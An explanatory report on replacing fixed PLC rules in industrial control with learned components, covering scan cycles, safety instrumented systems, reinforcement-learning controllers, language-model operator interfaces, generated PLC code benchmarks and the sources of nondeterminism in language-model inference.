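# Learned components in place of fixed rules in industrial control, and what moderation rules can guarantee

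## What did fixed rules give an industrial controller?

Factories, power stations, waterworks and pipelines depend on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in a 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target and calculates a correction, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor makes it. Some loops repeat every few milliseconds and others every few minutes. Operators watch the process on screens and change the targets, but people often cannot act fast or regularly enough to do the controller's job themselves.

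In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a fixed program and sets actuators. Carmakers first adopted PLCs to replace racks of hard-wired relays. Ladder logic, one of the languages engineers still use to program them, looks like a relay wiring diagram, with two vertical rails and a rung for each rule.

Some plants now do part of this work with learned components, which are parts of a control system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. A learned component may set a value directly, advise an operator or write control code. Engineers can surround it with moderation rules, which inspect its inputs or outputs and pass, change, hold or block them. The distinction that matters here is whether an engineer wrote the rule or training produced it, and the label "AI"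 does not mark that distinction well. In their joint guidance on AI in OT, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, count ladder logic and one class of safety system among non-learning AI techniques.

### One scan of a PLC

A running PLC repeats the same loop, and engineers call each pass a scan or a cycle. Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2014), a manual for its S7-1500 controllers, describes the steps. The operating system starts a timer. The processor copies the input values into an area of memory called the process image. It then runs the engineer's program on those copied values and writes the results to a second area, the image of the outputs. The processor copies these results to the output modules, which switch the physical equipment. Finally, the operating system checks how long the pass took and restarts the timer.

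Other descriptions start the loop at a different point. In Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2018), a later edition, the pass begins with writing the outputs. Rockwell Automation's *Execution rules* has eight steps because it includes exchanging variables with other controllers and saving retained values. Its last step is to sleep until the next cycle is due. The order of work is otherwise the same.

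The controller copies its inputs at the start of each pass so that every rule in the pass uses the same values. Otherwise, one rule could use a temperature of 82.9 °C and another, a millisecond later, 83.1 °C. But copying the inputs also delays the response to changes. If a signal changes just after the read, the rules don't use the new value until the next pass, and the output changes only at the end of that pass. The reaction can therefore take up to about two cycles, plus any delay in the wiring and equipment.

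Cycle length varies because a conditional branch can lengthen or shorten the program, and urgent tasks and network communication can interrupt it. In one Siemens example, the cycle ranges from 7 to 12 milliseconds. A watchdog, a timer that monitors the program, keeps this variation within bounds. Its default limit is 150 milliseconds, and engineers can change it. When a cycle overruns, the controller calls an error routine, or goes to STOP if the engineer has not loaded one. It also goes to STOP if the cycle is still unfinished after a second period of the same length. With the default settings, an endless loop therefore stops the controller after about 300 milliseconds, unless the program keeps restarting the timer with a special instruction. In the 2018 edition, Siemens writes that the processor always stops on the second consecutive timeout. Schneider Electric uses two thresholds. A scan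 that exceeds its planned period only sets a flag, while one that exceeds the watchdog limit halts the PLC until someone has analysed and corrected the fault.

The bound on a scan is partly an estimate and partly an enforced limit. The program usually finishes before the limit because it is a finite list of simple instructions. If it doesn't, the controller stops instead of sending a command indefinitely late. Engineers can weaken the bound by relying heavily on hardware interrupts, which are signals that break into the cycle to run urgent code. Siemens warns that this makes timing less predictable and recommends keeping interrupts for a few selected events.

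### Four properties under one word

Engineers call a fixed-rule controller deterministic, but the word covers several properties that need not occur together. When NIST writes that some operational technology needs deterministic responses, it is referring to timing, specifically delay and jitter. A programmer who uses the word usually means that the same input always produces the same output.

Repeatable output means that the same inputs and the same internal state always give the same command. A PLC program keeps timers, counters and latches from one scan to the next, so two identical temperature readings can lead to different commands if a timer runs out between them. With a complete log that includes the internal state, an engineer can replay an incident and get the same commands. A test that passed once will also pass again if it starts from the same state.

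Bounded timing and repeatable output are separate properties. A program that drew a random number on every scan could finish within its 10 milliseconds and still issue different commands for the same inputs. A long optimisation routine could compute the same answer every time but deliver it too late to use.

Fixed rules also gave the controller logic that a person can read. A second engineer can review a rung of ladder logic before the plant starts, and an electrician can find out why a motor will not start by following its rung to the open contact. This advantage shrinks as the program grows. A program of several thousand rungs is still readable line by line, but it is hard for anyone to understand as a whole.

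The last property is a list of failure modes that engineers can draw up in advance. For a relay the list is short: stuck open, stuck closed, slow to move. Engineers can work out the consequence of each on paper. Ordinary programmable electronics have this property only in part. According to *Control systems*, undated guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for major-hazard sites, the international standard IEC 61508 places heavier demands on subsystems without well-defined behaviour, such as programmable systems. HSE also warns that motor control centres with digital addressing introduce failure modes that are not readily predictable. Learned components therefore worsen a problem that software had already introduced.

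A replacement for fixed rules may preserve some of these four properties and lose others, so it helps to consider them separately. For example, a trained network whose weights no longer change can give repeatable outputs within a fixed time, but no one can read from its weights why it gave them.

### A repeatable rule can be wrong

None of these properties makes a rule correct. Safety engineers usually divide failures into two kinds, as an article in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of occupational safety explains. Random hardware failures come from wear and occur unpredictably. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification or design and appear under particular conditions, such as a certain combination of inputs, an environmental condition, or wrong data from a sensor or an operator. Because the controller is repeatable, a systematic failure will recur whenever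 the same conditions do. A wrong threshold causes an error on every scan in which the threshold matters and on no others, so the mistake can go unnoticed for years if such scans are rare.

A second copy doesn't help either, because two PLCs running the same program on the same inputs will issue the same wrong command. HSE calls redundant control processors of identical design extremely vulnerable to "common mode failure". The more general name is common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several protections at once.

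*Out of control* (2003), published by the regulator HSE, draws on a 1995 analysis of 34 control-system incidents. A trade-press summary, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, breaks them down by primary cause: inadequate specification 44%, changes after commissioning 20%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, and installation and commissioning 6%. In about 15 of the 34 cases, then, the engineers had specified the wrong thing or too little, and in about 22 the fault was there before normal operation began. These shares can't serve as failure rates for present-day plants, because the analysis is old and small and HSE used the incidents to teach lessons about preventable defects. They are still evidence against the claim that fixed logic was safe because it was fixed.

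### Basic control and the separate safety system

A controller can act wrongly even when nothing in it has broken, and plants with serious hazards do not rely on it alone. HSE distinguishes the basic control system, which keeps the process within its normal operating limits, from protection systems, which act when the process moves towards the limits of safe operation. Companies install basic control systems mainly for economic reasons. For a control system that is not classed as safety-related, HSE accepts no claim better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or roughly eleven years of continuous running. Risk assessors treat the failure of such a system as an event that can start an accident, and they do not count the system among the measures that reduce the risk.

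The best-known kind of protection is the safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators whose only task is to bring the process to a safe state. According to NIST, an SIS has one or more safety functions, each of which acts when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Historically, engineers kept the SIS physically separate from the control system and unconnected to it, so that a failure in one could not impair the other. Some newer designs let the two communicate, and some vendors combine them in a single device. This gives the control system useful information from the SIS, but the designer has more to prove, because HSE asks for an explicit account of how the two stay independent wherever they share components, power, wiring routes or maintenance staff.

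Protection systems use trips and interlocks. A trip responds to a process that has already gone too far, and HSE advises against letting it reset itself without good justification. An interlock is a rule that forbids an action unless stated machine conditions hold. IEC (2005), an introduction to IEC 61508, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade that cannot run while its cover is open. Once the cover is shut, the interlock permits the blade to run again without anyone resetting it. The machine state is the set of current values on which such a rule depends, such as the position of the cover, the temperature or the speed. The rule uses sensor readings, which can differ from the real condition of the equipment. HSE gives the example of a stirred reactor, where a sensor measuring the shaft's speed will not detect that the blades have fallen off, but a torque measurement will.

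The safe state is a condition in which the equipment does no harm. For much machinery this is power off, so designers choose actuators that move to the tripped position when they lose power or signal, such as a valve that a spring closes. Other processes need continued action. A reactor with a heat-producing reaction may need emergency cooling or an injection of inhibitor, which depend on electricity, air or water still being available.

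In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a work cell they built for a walking robot, with a light curtain across the open side and a fail-safe PLC to order a stop. They could assess this chain by established methods up to the point where the stop command leaves the PLC. The usual next step is for a pair of contactors to cut the power, but a two-legged robot without power falls over. To stop safely, it has to stand still and keep its balance, which requires its own control software to keep working. Ding and colleagues found no certified way to provide this, and they do not claim that the cell as a whole meets a safety grade.

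The safety integrity level (SIL) is such a grade. IEC 61508 defines four, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, each with a numerical limit on how often a safety function may fail, and the limits get stricter at each level. The SIL concerns how dependably a function must work, not what it must do. In its slides on the standard, IEC (2022) stresses that safety integrity covers dangerous failures from both random hardware faults and systematic causes, including software. Engineers can predict a hardware failure rate from the reliability of the parts and the interval between tests. For software, according to HSE, the standard gives guidance on development methods suited to each level. A SIL applies to a complete function, from sensor to actuator, so buying a logic unit with a SIL certificate does not by itself give the function that SIL, especially since the actuator is often the least reliable part of a trip.

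### From field devices to business networks

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model, a hierarchy of levels, to describe the position of this equipment. The version below follows CISA and ASD's ACSC.

| Level | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Sensors and actuators |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, line or cell | Operator screens; supervisory systems that collect readings and send commands |
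| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Production management systems; historians, which store past readings |
| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | Corporate IT; analysis of data exported from the plant |

An SIS has parts at the two lowest levels, beside the basic control system and ideally independent of it. A component's level is a good indication of how quickly its mistakes have physical effects. A wrong figure in a level 4 maintenance forecast ordinarily has to get past a planner and perhaps a technician before any equipment moves, while a wrong output at level 1 reaches the valve at the end of the same scan. Timing requirements are also tighter at lower levels, and CISA and ASD's ACSC caution that AI systems may not meet them, which matters most where the system takes an active part in control.

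### A heated vessel

An imaginary plant brings these parts together; its numbers are inventions for illustration. A vessel holds a liquid that must never exceed 95 °C. An electric heater, the only source of heat, raises the temperature by at most 0.2 °C per second. A level gauge and a thermometer feed a PLC, whose control rule allows heating only with the level above 20% and the measured temperature below 83 °C, a threshold that leaves room for measurement error and delay. In structured text, a PLC language that resembles Pascal, the rule takes two lines:

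```
HeatingAllowed := (Level > 20.0) AND (Temperature < 83.0);
Heater := HeatRequest AND HeatingAllowed;
```

The first line is an interlock. In the second line, `HeatRequest` comes from a fixed batch sequence that requests heat at certain stages. The heater runs only if the sequence requests heat and the interlock permits it. Both lines run on every scan.

Separately, an SIS trip cuts the heater at 90 °C. It has its own thermometer, logic and contactor in the heater's supply, and once the contactor opens, it stays open until a person resets it. Even at full power, the vessel would take 25 seconds to heat from 90 °C to the limit. The safe state is heater off, which would not be enough if the liquid could keep heating itself.

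All four properties are easy to see in this interlock. It has no memory, so a level of 60% and a reading of 82.9 °C always permit heating, and a reading of 83.0 °C never does. The temperature can rise by at most 0.002 °C during a 10-millisecond scan, and by only 0.06 °C in the 300 milliseconds before a Siemens controller at its default settings aborts a program. A reviewer has to check two conditions and their four combinations, only one of which allows heating. There are also few hardware failures to consider. If the PLC's thermometer sticks at 60 °C, the rule keeps permitting heat, and if the PLC's contactor welds shut, the command to switch off has no effect. In both cases, the trip has to act.

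Suppose the engineer mounted the PLC's thermometer at 30% of the vessel's height. When the level is between 20% and 30%, the probe is in the cooler vapour above the liquid and reads low, so the rule permits heating that it should forbid, even though the program runs exactly as written. Tests at a level of 60% will not reveal the mistake, however many are run. A single test at 25% will reveal it if the tester compares the reading with the liquid's true temperature. If the engineer had mounted the SIS thermometer at the same height, the trip would share the error, and the plant would have no working protection in that range despite having two separate systems.

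In those lines, a trained controller or a language model could supply `HeatRequest`, with the interlock still in force, or set `Heater` directly, which leaves only the trip. HSE, in guidance written when parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts, already treated a learning system in direct control of a process as novel and asked for an adequate assessment of the risks. A language model may lack even the first of the four properties. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that engineers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input does not always produce the same response. What changes if a learned component chooses the heater command while the vessel, its heater and its 95 °C limit stay the same?

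## Which learned components have replaced fixed rules, and what varies in each?

For the heated vessel, what varies depends on which kind of learned component chooses the command. Companies and researchers have used four kinds with industrial controllers. The first is a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which sets values on every cycle. The second is a language model that turns an operator's sentence into advice or a value. The third is a language model that writes the PLC program, which then runs without the model. The fourth is an agent, a language model that calls software tools in a loop, with each result feeding into the next call. A trained controller usually has no randomness in operation, and the randomness in generating a PLC program ends before the plant starts.

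### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions, gets a numerical reward for the results and gradually adjusts a policy, the function that turns measurements into an action. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, developed one such algorithm, FKDPP, with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco have commissioned several FKDPP agents at the Fadhili gas plant, according to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, an undated trade-press article based on the companies' account. The agents control the unit that removes acid gases. In such a unit, an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the raw gas, and steam then drives them out so that the plant can reuse the solution.

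Engineers would normally use one of two older methods for this work. A PID controller computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, using three constants that an engineer tunes. Model-predictive control uses a mathematical model of the process to plan several steps ahead. Operators at Fadhili report far fewer manual interventions, so the agents seem to have taken over some human adjustments as well. The existing control system stayed in place, with its safety and interlock functions intact.

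The companies report saving 10–15% of amine and steam and about 5% of power, and call these results preliminary. They name no baseline period. Feed gas composition and outside temperature also affect such a unit, so readers can't tell from these figures how much of the saving is due to the agents.

Engineer Live describes FKDPP as working without a predefined model of the process. Yokogawa's engineers did build a detailed plant simulator, however, and they trained the agents in it and tested them against a range of disturbances, then introduced them one subsection at a time. The process model is therefore used in training rather than in the controller. If the simulator is wrong about how fast the solution heats up, for example, the trained policy can carry that error into the plant, and engineers could not find it by reading the controller's code.

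When training ends, engineers can freeze the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusted. The controller is then an ordinary function,

$$u = \pi_\theta(x),$$

where *x* stands for the measurements, *θ* for the weights and *u* for the command. The same measurements give the same command. Some training methods produce a policy that draws its action at random from a distribution, but engineers can switch this off in operation by always taking the most probable action. The number of calculations is normally the same on every cycle too, which makes the timing easy to bound. A frozen controller can therefore keep the repeatable output and bounded timing of fixed rules, but it loses their readable logic and their list of known failure modes.

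This loss matters most with unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the vessel's heater controller was trained only on levels between 40% and 90%. At 22% it still produces a command, and the same one every time, but its training does not show whether that command is sensible. An engineer can work out what the two-line interlock does at 22% by reading it, but has to run the network to find out what it does, and the result at 22% does not show what it will do at 24%. Fixed rules can also react sharply to a small change, as the interlock does between 82.9 °C and 83.0 °C, but the engineer who wrote the rule chose where that jump occurs.

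The companies also claim that the agents can adapt to scenarios that their training did not explicitly include. Good evidence would be the agents' results on each of a set of disturbances that the engineers had kept out of training.

Learning during operation changes the picture. The weights then depend on time, and each new experience alters them:

$$u_t = \pi_{\theta_t}(x_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \Delta(x_t, u_t, r_t),$$

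where *r* is the reward and *Δ* is whatever correction the algorithm computes. Strictly speaking, such a controller can still be deterministic, since the weights are part of its internal state. But that state now reflects the controller's whole operating history. The same temperature and level can lead to one command on Monday and another on Friday, and a test that the controller passed on Monday was a test of different weights. To replay an incident, an engineer needs a copy of the weights from that moment. Many learning algorithms also have to explore, which means deliberately trying actions other than the best one known so far. In a simulator that costs nothing, but in a plant it introduces real randomness into the commands.

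Engineers can avoid most of this by collecting data in operation, retraining offline and releasing the result as a new, frozen version. How long any test result at Fadhili remains valid depends on whether the plant works this way, which is unclear from the public account.

### Language models that advise or write a value

A language model that only advises operators replaces a search through manuals or a call to a colleague. Two operators who describe the same alarm may get different advice, but the operator still decides whether to act on it and makes any change to the equipment. Everything after that decision works as before.

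Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, let the model write the value itself. Their system replaces the touch screen and its nested menus. An operator can ask for a temperature 20% lower, and the model responds by calling one of three tools, which read a value, overwrite it or adjust it by some amount. The tools are Python functions that connect to the PLC through OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data with industrial equipment. The functions, the arithmetic and the PLC's program remain hard-coded. The choice of tool, the parameter it applies to and the number it receives can vary.

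The researchers tested five models on a Siemens PLC with four parameters, giving each model 50 commands that changed between one and four of them. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano got 48 right, GPT-5 mini got 49, and two open-weight models, gpt-oss:20b and Qwen3:32b, got 45 each. One of the 15 failures in 250 attempts was only a request for confirmation. Nine involved a wrong sign. For instance, when told to reduce the motor speed by 10, GPT-5 passed 10 instead of −10 to the adjusting tool, and the motor sped up. In three cases a model ran a tool twice, so that an increase of 20 became 40. GPT-5 nano set the speed to 5 when told to reduce it by 5.

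Hofmann and colleagues left the arithmetic to ordinary code, partly to keep the operation deterministic. The code always added the number it received correctly; the sign errors occurred earlier, when the model turned a sentence into a number. The researchers also tested each command only once on each model, so the scores do not distinguish commands that a model always gets wrong from those it gets wrong occasionally. This matters in a plant because an engineer can find a consistent error with a single test, while a command that fails only occasionally may pass ten tests and then fail in service.

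They then moved the system to an industrial machine in which a robot sprays polymer onto bundles of cable. One model transcribes the operator's speech, and another, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, produces the tool calls. To start a job, the software writes a phrase such as "Apply Coating" into a variable, and the PLC runs a sequence that engineers programmed beforehand. The model can pick a sequence and change parameters such as the application speed, but it doesn't steer the robot's movements. It can also read each parameter's minimum and maximum, but that doesn't ensure that it stays within them. The 90–98% scores come from the demonstrator and don't apply to this machine, which uses a model that was not among the five and adds a transcription step that can introduce errors.

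The spoken reply is also a weak safeguard. The same language model generates it in a second run, using the request and the tool's result, so a reply such as "I increased the speed by 20%" can be wrong. An operator who wants to know the speed has to check the value in the PLC.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, such as a minus sign. At each step the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

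$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *T* is a setting called the temperature, which is unrelated to heat. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token. At *T* = 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token instead.

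In an invented example, only two tokens are possible, a minus sign with a score of 2 and the digit 1 with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the minus sign has a probability of 73%, so the system would leave it out in more than a quarter of runs and raise a value that it should lower. The minus sign's probability rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and to above 99.99% at 0.1. Lowering the temperature fixes the problem only because the correct token has the higher score. If the scores were swapped, the system would be wrong in most runs at a temperature of 1 and in almost all of them at 0.1.

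The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary, compares this to a simulation, because the decoder samples but a run is reproducible if the seed, weights, input and numerical environment are all the same. Engineers who host the model themselves can set the first three, but the numerical environment is harder to control.

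### Different answers at temperature zero

The same request often gives different texts even at temperature zero, where no token is drawn at random. This happens because computers round after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers for each token. If the order changes, the last digits of the scores may change too, and if two tokens are nearly tied, the model may pick the other one. From then on the two texts differ, because each token becomes part of the input for the next.

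Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that a language model's output for the same input varies mostly because the batch size changes. A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. Its size depends on the server's load and determines how the graphics processor splits up its sums. Many engineers had attributed the variation to the processor's thousands of parallel threads, which can finish in a different order each time. But when the paper's test program multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, it got exactly the same result each time. The calculations in a language model's normal operation are repeatable in this sense.

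*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When the server has only one request, two parts of the processor share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). When there are four requests, each part handles whole requests, and the sum becomes ((a + b) + c) + d. Both orders are valid and repeatable, but users cannot see who else is using the server, so to them the result varies for no apparent reason.

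Thinking Machines Lab sent a large model, Qwen3-235B, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". The lab then replaced the three operations whose order of addition depended on the batch with batch-invariant versions, which always add in the same order, and all 1,000 texts came out the same.

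Caching, like batching, can make a model answer the same request differently. Servers often store the intermediate results for the beginning of a request and reuse them when another request starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (September 2026) examined this with requests sent one at a time, so that no batch could interfere. It explains that reusing stored results changes how many tokens the processor handles in one pass, which can change the arithmetic. A plant that runs a model on its own server for a single operator has largely removed the batch effect, but caching can still affect its control assistant, which sends the same long instructions with every command.

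### The price of reproducible inference

Fixing the order of addition prevents the processor from choosing the fastest way to do each sum. Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Processing 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after one component was improved. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, built on these methods. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of the SGLang version at about 34%. The overhead is probably higher on servers that rely on cached results, because the SGLang team ran its speed tests with the cache switched off, according to *Same Request, Different Answer*.

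Later measurements were less encouraging. In *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a reproducible answer forced the whole batch onto the slower calculations and cut the server's output by 56%. *LLM-42* proposes generating text the fast way, checking it with a fixed order of addition and going back where the two disagree, so that only the requests that must be reproducible need the extra work. Zhao and colleagues found losses of up to 74% with batch-invariant calculations. Their system, CoRun, leaves most of the fast calculations unchanged and keeps the shape of the work constant by processing each incoming request by itself and then filling every batch up to the same size with dummy entries. This raised output by 15–324% over the batch-invariant method.

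CoRun's guarantee has a mathematical proof, but it holds only for the same weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among processors. A new graphics card or a software update can change the arithmetic. The accompanying test was also fairly easy. For each of three models, it compared 32 requests run alone and in a batch of 32, with up to 8 tokens generated per request. In the Feynman experiment, the first difference appeared only at the 103rd token, so a test of 8 tokens would have missed it. For longer texts, the evidence is the proof, which depends on assumptions about the individual calculations.

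Most of these drawbacks concern services with many simultaneous users. One operator who gives a few commands an hour would hardly notice if each took 60% longer. CoRun would suit that operator badly because, with a single active request, most of its work goes into dummy entries, and enough of these make it slower than the method it improves on. A plant that uses a model over the internet has less control over variation. According to Hydari and Iqbal, a seed usually cannot remove the variation in a managed service, where the customer does not control the batches, the routing or the numerical routines.

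Making output reproducible can also slow a model down. In one measurement by Zhao and colleagues, producing one more token for each of 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary calculations, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. Even 19.4 milliseconds is longer than the whole 10-millisecond scan in the vessel example, and a complete answer needs many tokens, so the total time varies with its length. Language models of this size can therefore supply a target for a loop that runs every few minutes, but they can't replace the PLC in a fast one.

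### Models that write PLC code

A model that writes control code replaces part of an engineer's drafting work. The controller is still a PLC running a fixed program. The model may produce different programs from identical requests, but the PLC runs only the one that an engineer has approved and loaded.

Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, describe an assistant built on this separation. Its four levels are advice, code, compilation and deployment. The model only writes text and code, while the engineer starts the compilation and must confirm before anything reaches the PLC. They demonstrated it on a small plant that sorts coloured discs. The developers had to tell the model where the magazines were and which way the conveyor ran, because the lists of signals and labels didn't show the machine's layout. Kersting and Benndorf have not yet published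 a quantitative evaluation.

The most relevant source for numbers is *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs generated programs against a simulated plant. On every scan, the simulator passes the program's outputs to the simulated devices, moves the devices and any workpieces accordingly, and derives the next sensor readings from the result. This catches mistakes that can't be seen in the code alone. In one example, a program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. The program compiles and its steps are in the right order, but if the gripper takes longer to close than the fixed wait, even within its specified range, the lift rises without the workpiece.

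The benchmark has 100 tasks, each tested under several conditions, such as slower devices or a different starting position, for a total of 473 cases. Easy tasks require the program to manage a single function, medium tasks link several functions of one job, and hard tasks involve independent jobs that share equipment or space. To check the scoring, the researchers wrote a reference program for every task, and these programs succeeded in all 473 cases without a safety violation. They also wrote 542 deliberately faulty programs, and the scoring rules flagged every one under at least one condition.

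Each of six models then wrote three programs per task, without tools, feedback or a second attempt. These are the results for GPT-5.5, which had the highest overall score:

| Measure | Result for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 84.0% of cases |
| Success on medium tasks | 84.1% of cases |
| Success on hard tasks | 24.5% of cases |
| Success overall | 62.7% of cases |
| Failure or safety violation after passing a check of program structure and signals | 37.3% of accepted cases |

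GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 61.2%, is too small to mean much. In 16 of GPT-5.5's 889 successful cases, the program reached the goal but broke a safety rule. On hard tasks that involved positioning and moving devices, the program broke at least one rule in 65% of the cases that ran.

Across three rounds of generation, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.4%, 61.1% and 63.4% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 56.0%, 55.0% and 49.3%. These totals can understate how much the programs vary, because a model may solve somewhat different tasks in each round. An engineer who wants a program for one machine depends on the success rate on that task, and three attempts are too few to estimate it.

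The loaded programs, by contrast, behaved repeatably. Kim and colleagues ran 1,205 of them on a second, independent runtime with the same simulated plant. The detailed records matched in 5,552 of 5,570 cases, and the verdicts on success and safety matched in every case. The 18 differences came from how the two runtimes convert times and handle numbers that are too large, so a fixed program is exactly repeatable only on a given runtime.

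The researchers also tried four published workflows in which software checks and repairs the generated code, and found no consistent improvement over GPT-5.5 alone. In one failure, a workflow called Agents4PLC generated both a program and the properties used to verify it. The program waited for confirmation that a receiver had the workpiece before opening the gripper, but the receiver could confirm only after the gripper had released it. The generated properties contained the same mistake, so the program passed verification and then waited forever. However, on the 11 tasks where Agents4PLC's final programs passed formal checks against the public requirements, they succeeded in 37 of 40 cases and broke no safety rules. These tasks may have been simpler, as the researchers caution that the groups differ in their mix.

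These percentages are not failure rates for real plants, because the simulator's responses have not been compared with physical equipment and no engineer reviewed the programs before they ran. The hard tasks also differ from the others in more than their dependencies. In the motion suite, hard tasks have 128 signals on average, while easy ones have 9. The results still undermine the idea that code is ready to use once it compiles. They also suggest treating every regenerated program as new, because if an engineer asks for one small change and the model rewrites the whole file, the earlier review no longer covers it.

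### Agents that call tools in a loop

An agent takes over some of the coordination that people do between systems: noticing a problem, looking up the history, comparing possible causes and starting a remedy. Hydari and Iqbal describe a cycle in which the agent's state in each round includes the goal, the conversation so far, the available tools and the condition of its surroundings. The model turns part of this state into text, ordinary software turns the text into an action, and the action produces an observation that becomes part of the next state. A small difference in one round can therefore lead to a different tool call and then a different series of events.

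They sort the sources of variation by where they enter. Applied to a plant, their scheme looks like this:

| Where variation enters | What may differ between two runs | What an engineer needs for a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The tokens drawn | The seed, with the same model and input |
| Serving | Batch, stored results, model version | Control over the server and its software |
| Input to the model | Retrieved procedures, earlier messages, list of tools | A full copy of what the model received |
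| Surrounding software | Retries, time-outs, the reading of the model's text | The same software version and the same timing |
| Tools and equipment | Sensor values, alarms, replies from databases | Recorded replies or a simulator |

Fixing the seed deals with only the first row. Suppose an agent supervises the heated vessel with the heater at full power. In one run it reads the temperature immediately. In another, a slow database reply delays the reading by two seconds, during which the liquid warms by up to 0.4 °C. The agent could then read 83.2 °C instead of 82.8 °C, which is on the other side of the interlock's threshold. The readings differ even though the model, seed and instructions are the same in both runs.

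Current products provide less evidence than the marketing suggests that agents can act on equipment. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, reports that Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced a collaboration on industrial agents on 21 October 2026. The first planned applications are control-system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy optimisation. According to the companies, the agents will "recommend or initiate corrective actions", while staff keep control of critical decisions. The products are still in development, and the announcement includes no test results. An agent that initiates actions, rather than recommending them to a person, needs a rule that defines which decisions are critical. Schneider Electric has a related system at CMPC, a pulp and paper company in Chile, where it has monitored the health of the control systems for three years, but this provides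 little evidence about agents that intervene.

According to an undated TechTarget feature on industrial agents, today's agents mostly coordinate work around the machines, for example by checking stock before a repair or choosing a technician. The feature also mentions a 2026 study of industrial companies in which the barriers to adoption included nondeterministic outputs, difficulty verifying results and a lack of qualification standards.

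*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes research prototypes that connect language models to equipment through a digital twin, a software counterpart that stays synchronised with the physical system. The twin describes the system's current state to the model and provides services that the model's output can invoke. These services and the control code beneath them remain conventional. In Xia's case studies and prototypes, the systems planned and carried out production tasks with high accuracy, but people still had to step in where safety was at stake.

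Xia uses agents because fixed rules can't handle goals and conditions that their writers didn't foresee, so every new product or layout requires manual reprogramming. The agents' ability to adapt is a real advantage, but it doesn't depend on randomness, because a system can respond differently to different situations and still respond the same way whenever one recurs. A plant that makes its agent's inference reproducible therefore loses speed but keeps the flexibility it bought the agent for.

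### Replay and correctness

When the language model in charge of `HeatRequest` outputs a request for heat at the wrong moment, an engineer can reproduce the error by repeating the request if the plant has stored the complete input, the weights, the seed and the software versions, and its server runs in a deterministic mode. The engineer can then change one thing at a time, such as the level reading or a sentence in the instructions, to find out what the error depends on. Incident investigators can do the same with a PLC. Without reproducible inference, they learn very little when an error doesn't reappear, since the cause may be gone or the server may only have been busier when the error occurred.

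A reproducible answer can still be wrong. With reproducible inference, GPT-5 would have left out the same minus sign every time that command arrived in the same context. Answers can also differ without being wrong. In the Feynman experiment, both versions were true at the point where the 1,000 texts first diverged, because Queens is part of New York City.

The guarantee also applies only to identical inputs. A thermometer reading of 82.8 °C instead of 82.9 °C is a different input, and the operator's next sentence will probably not repeat the last one word for word. When repeated runs disagree, engineers learn that two tokens were nearly tied and that a slight change in the input could change the result. Runs at temperature zero with a fixed order of addition always agree, so engineers have to sample at a higher temperature during testing to find these near-ties.

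## How does failure analysis change when a component is learned?

For random hardware failures in a system such as the heated vessel, safety engineers use failure rates. Suppose contactors of a certain type weld shut once in 100 years of service on average. If this rate λ stays constant, the probability that a given contactor has failed by time *t* is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t},$$

which comes to 9.5% after ten years. The figure applies to any plant that works its contactors about equally hard, so engineers can collect it in one place and use it in another.

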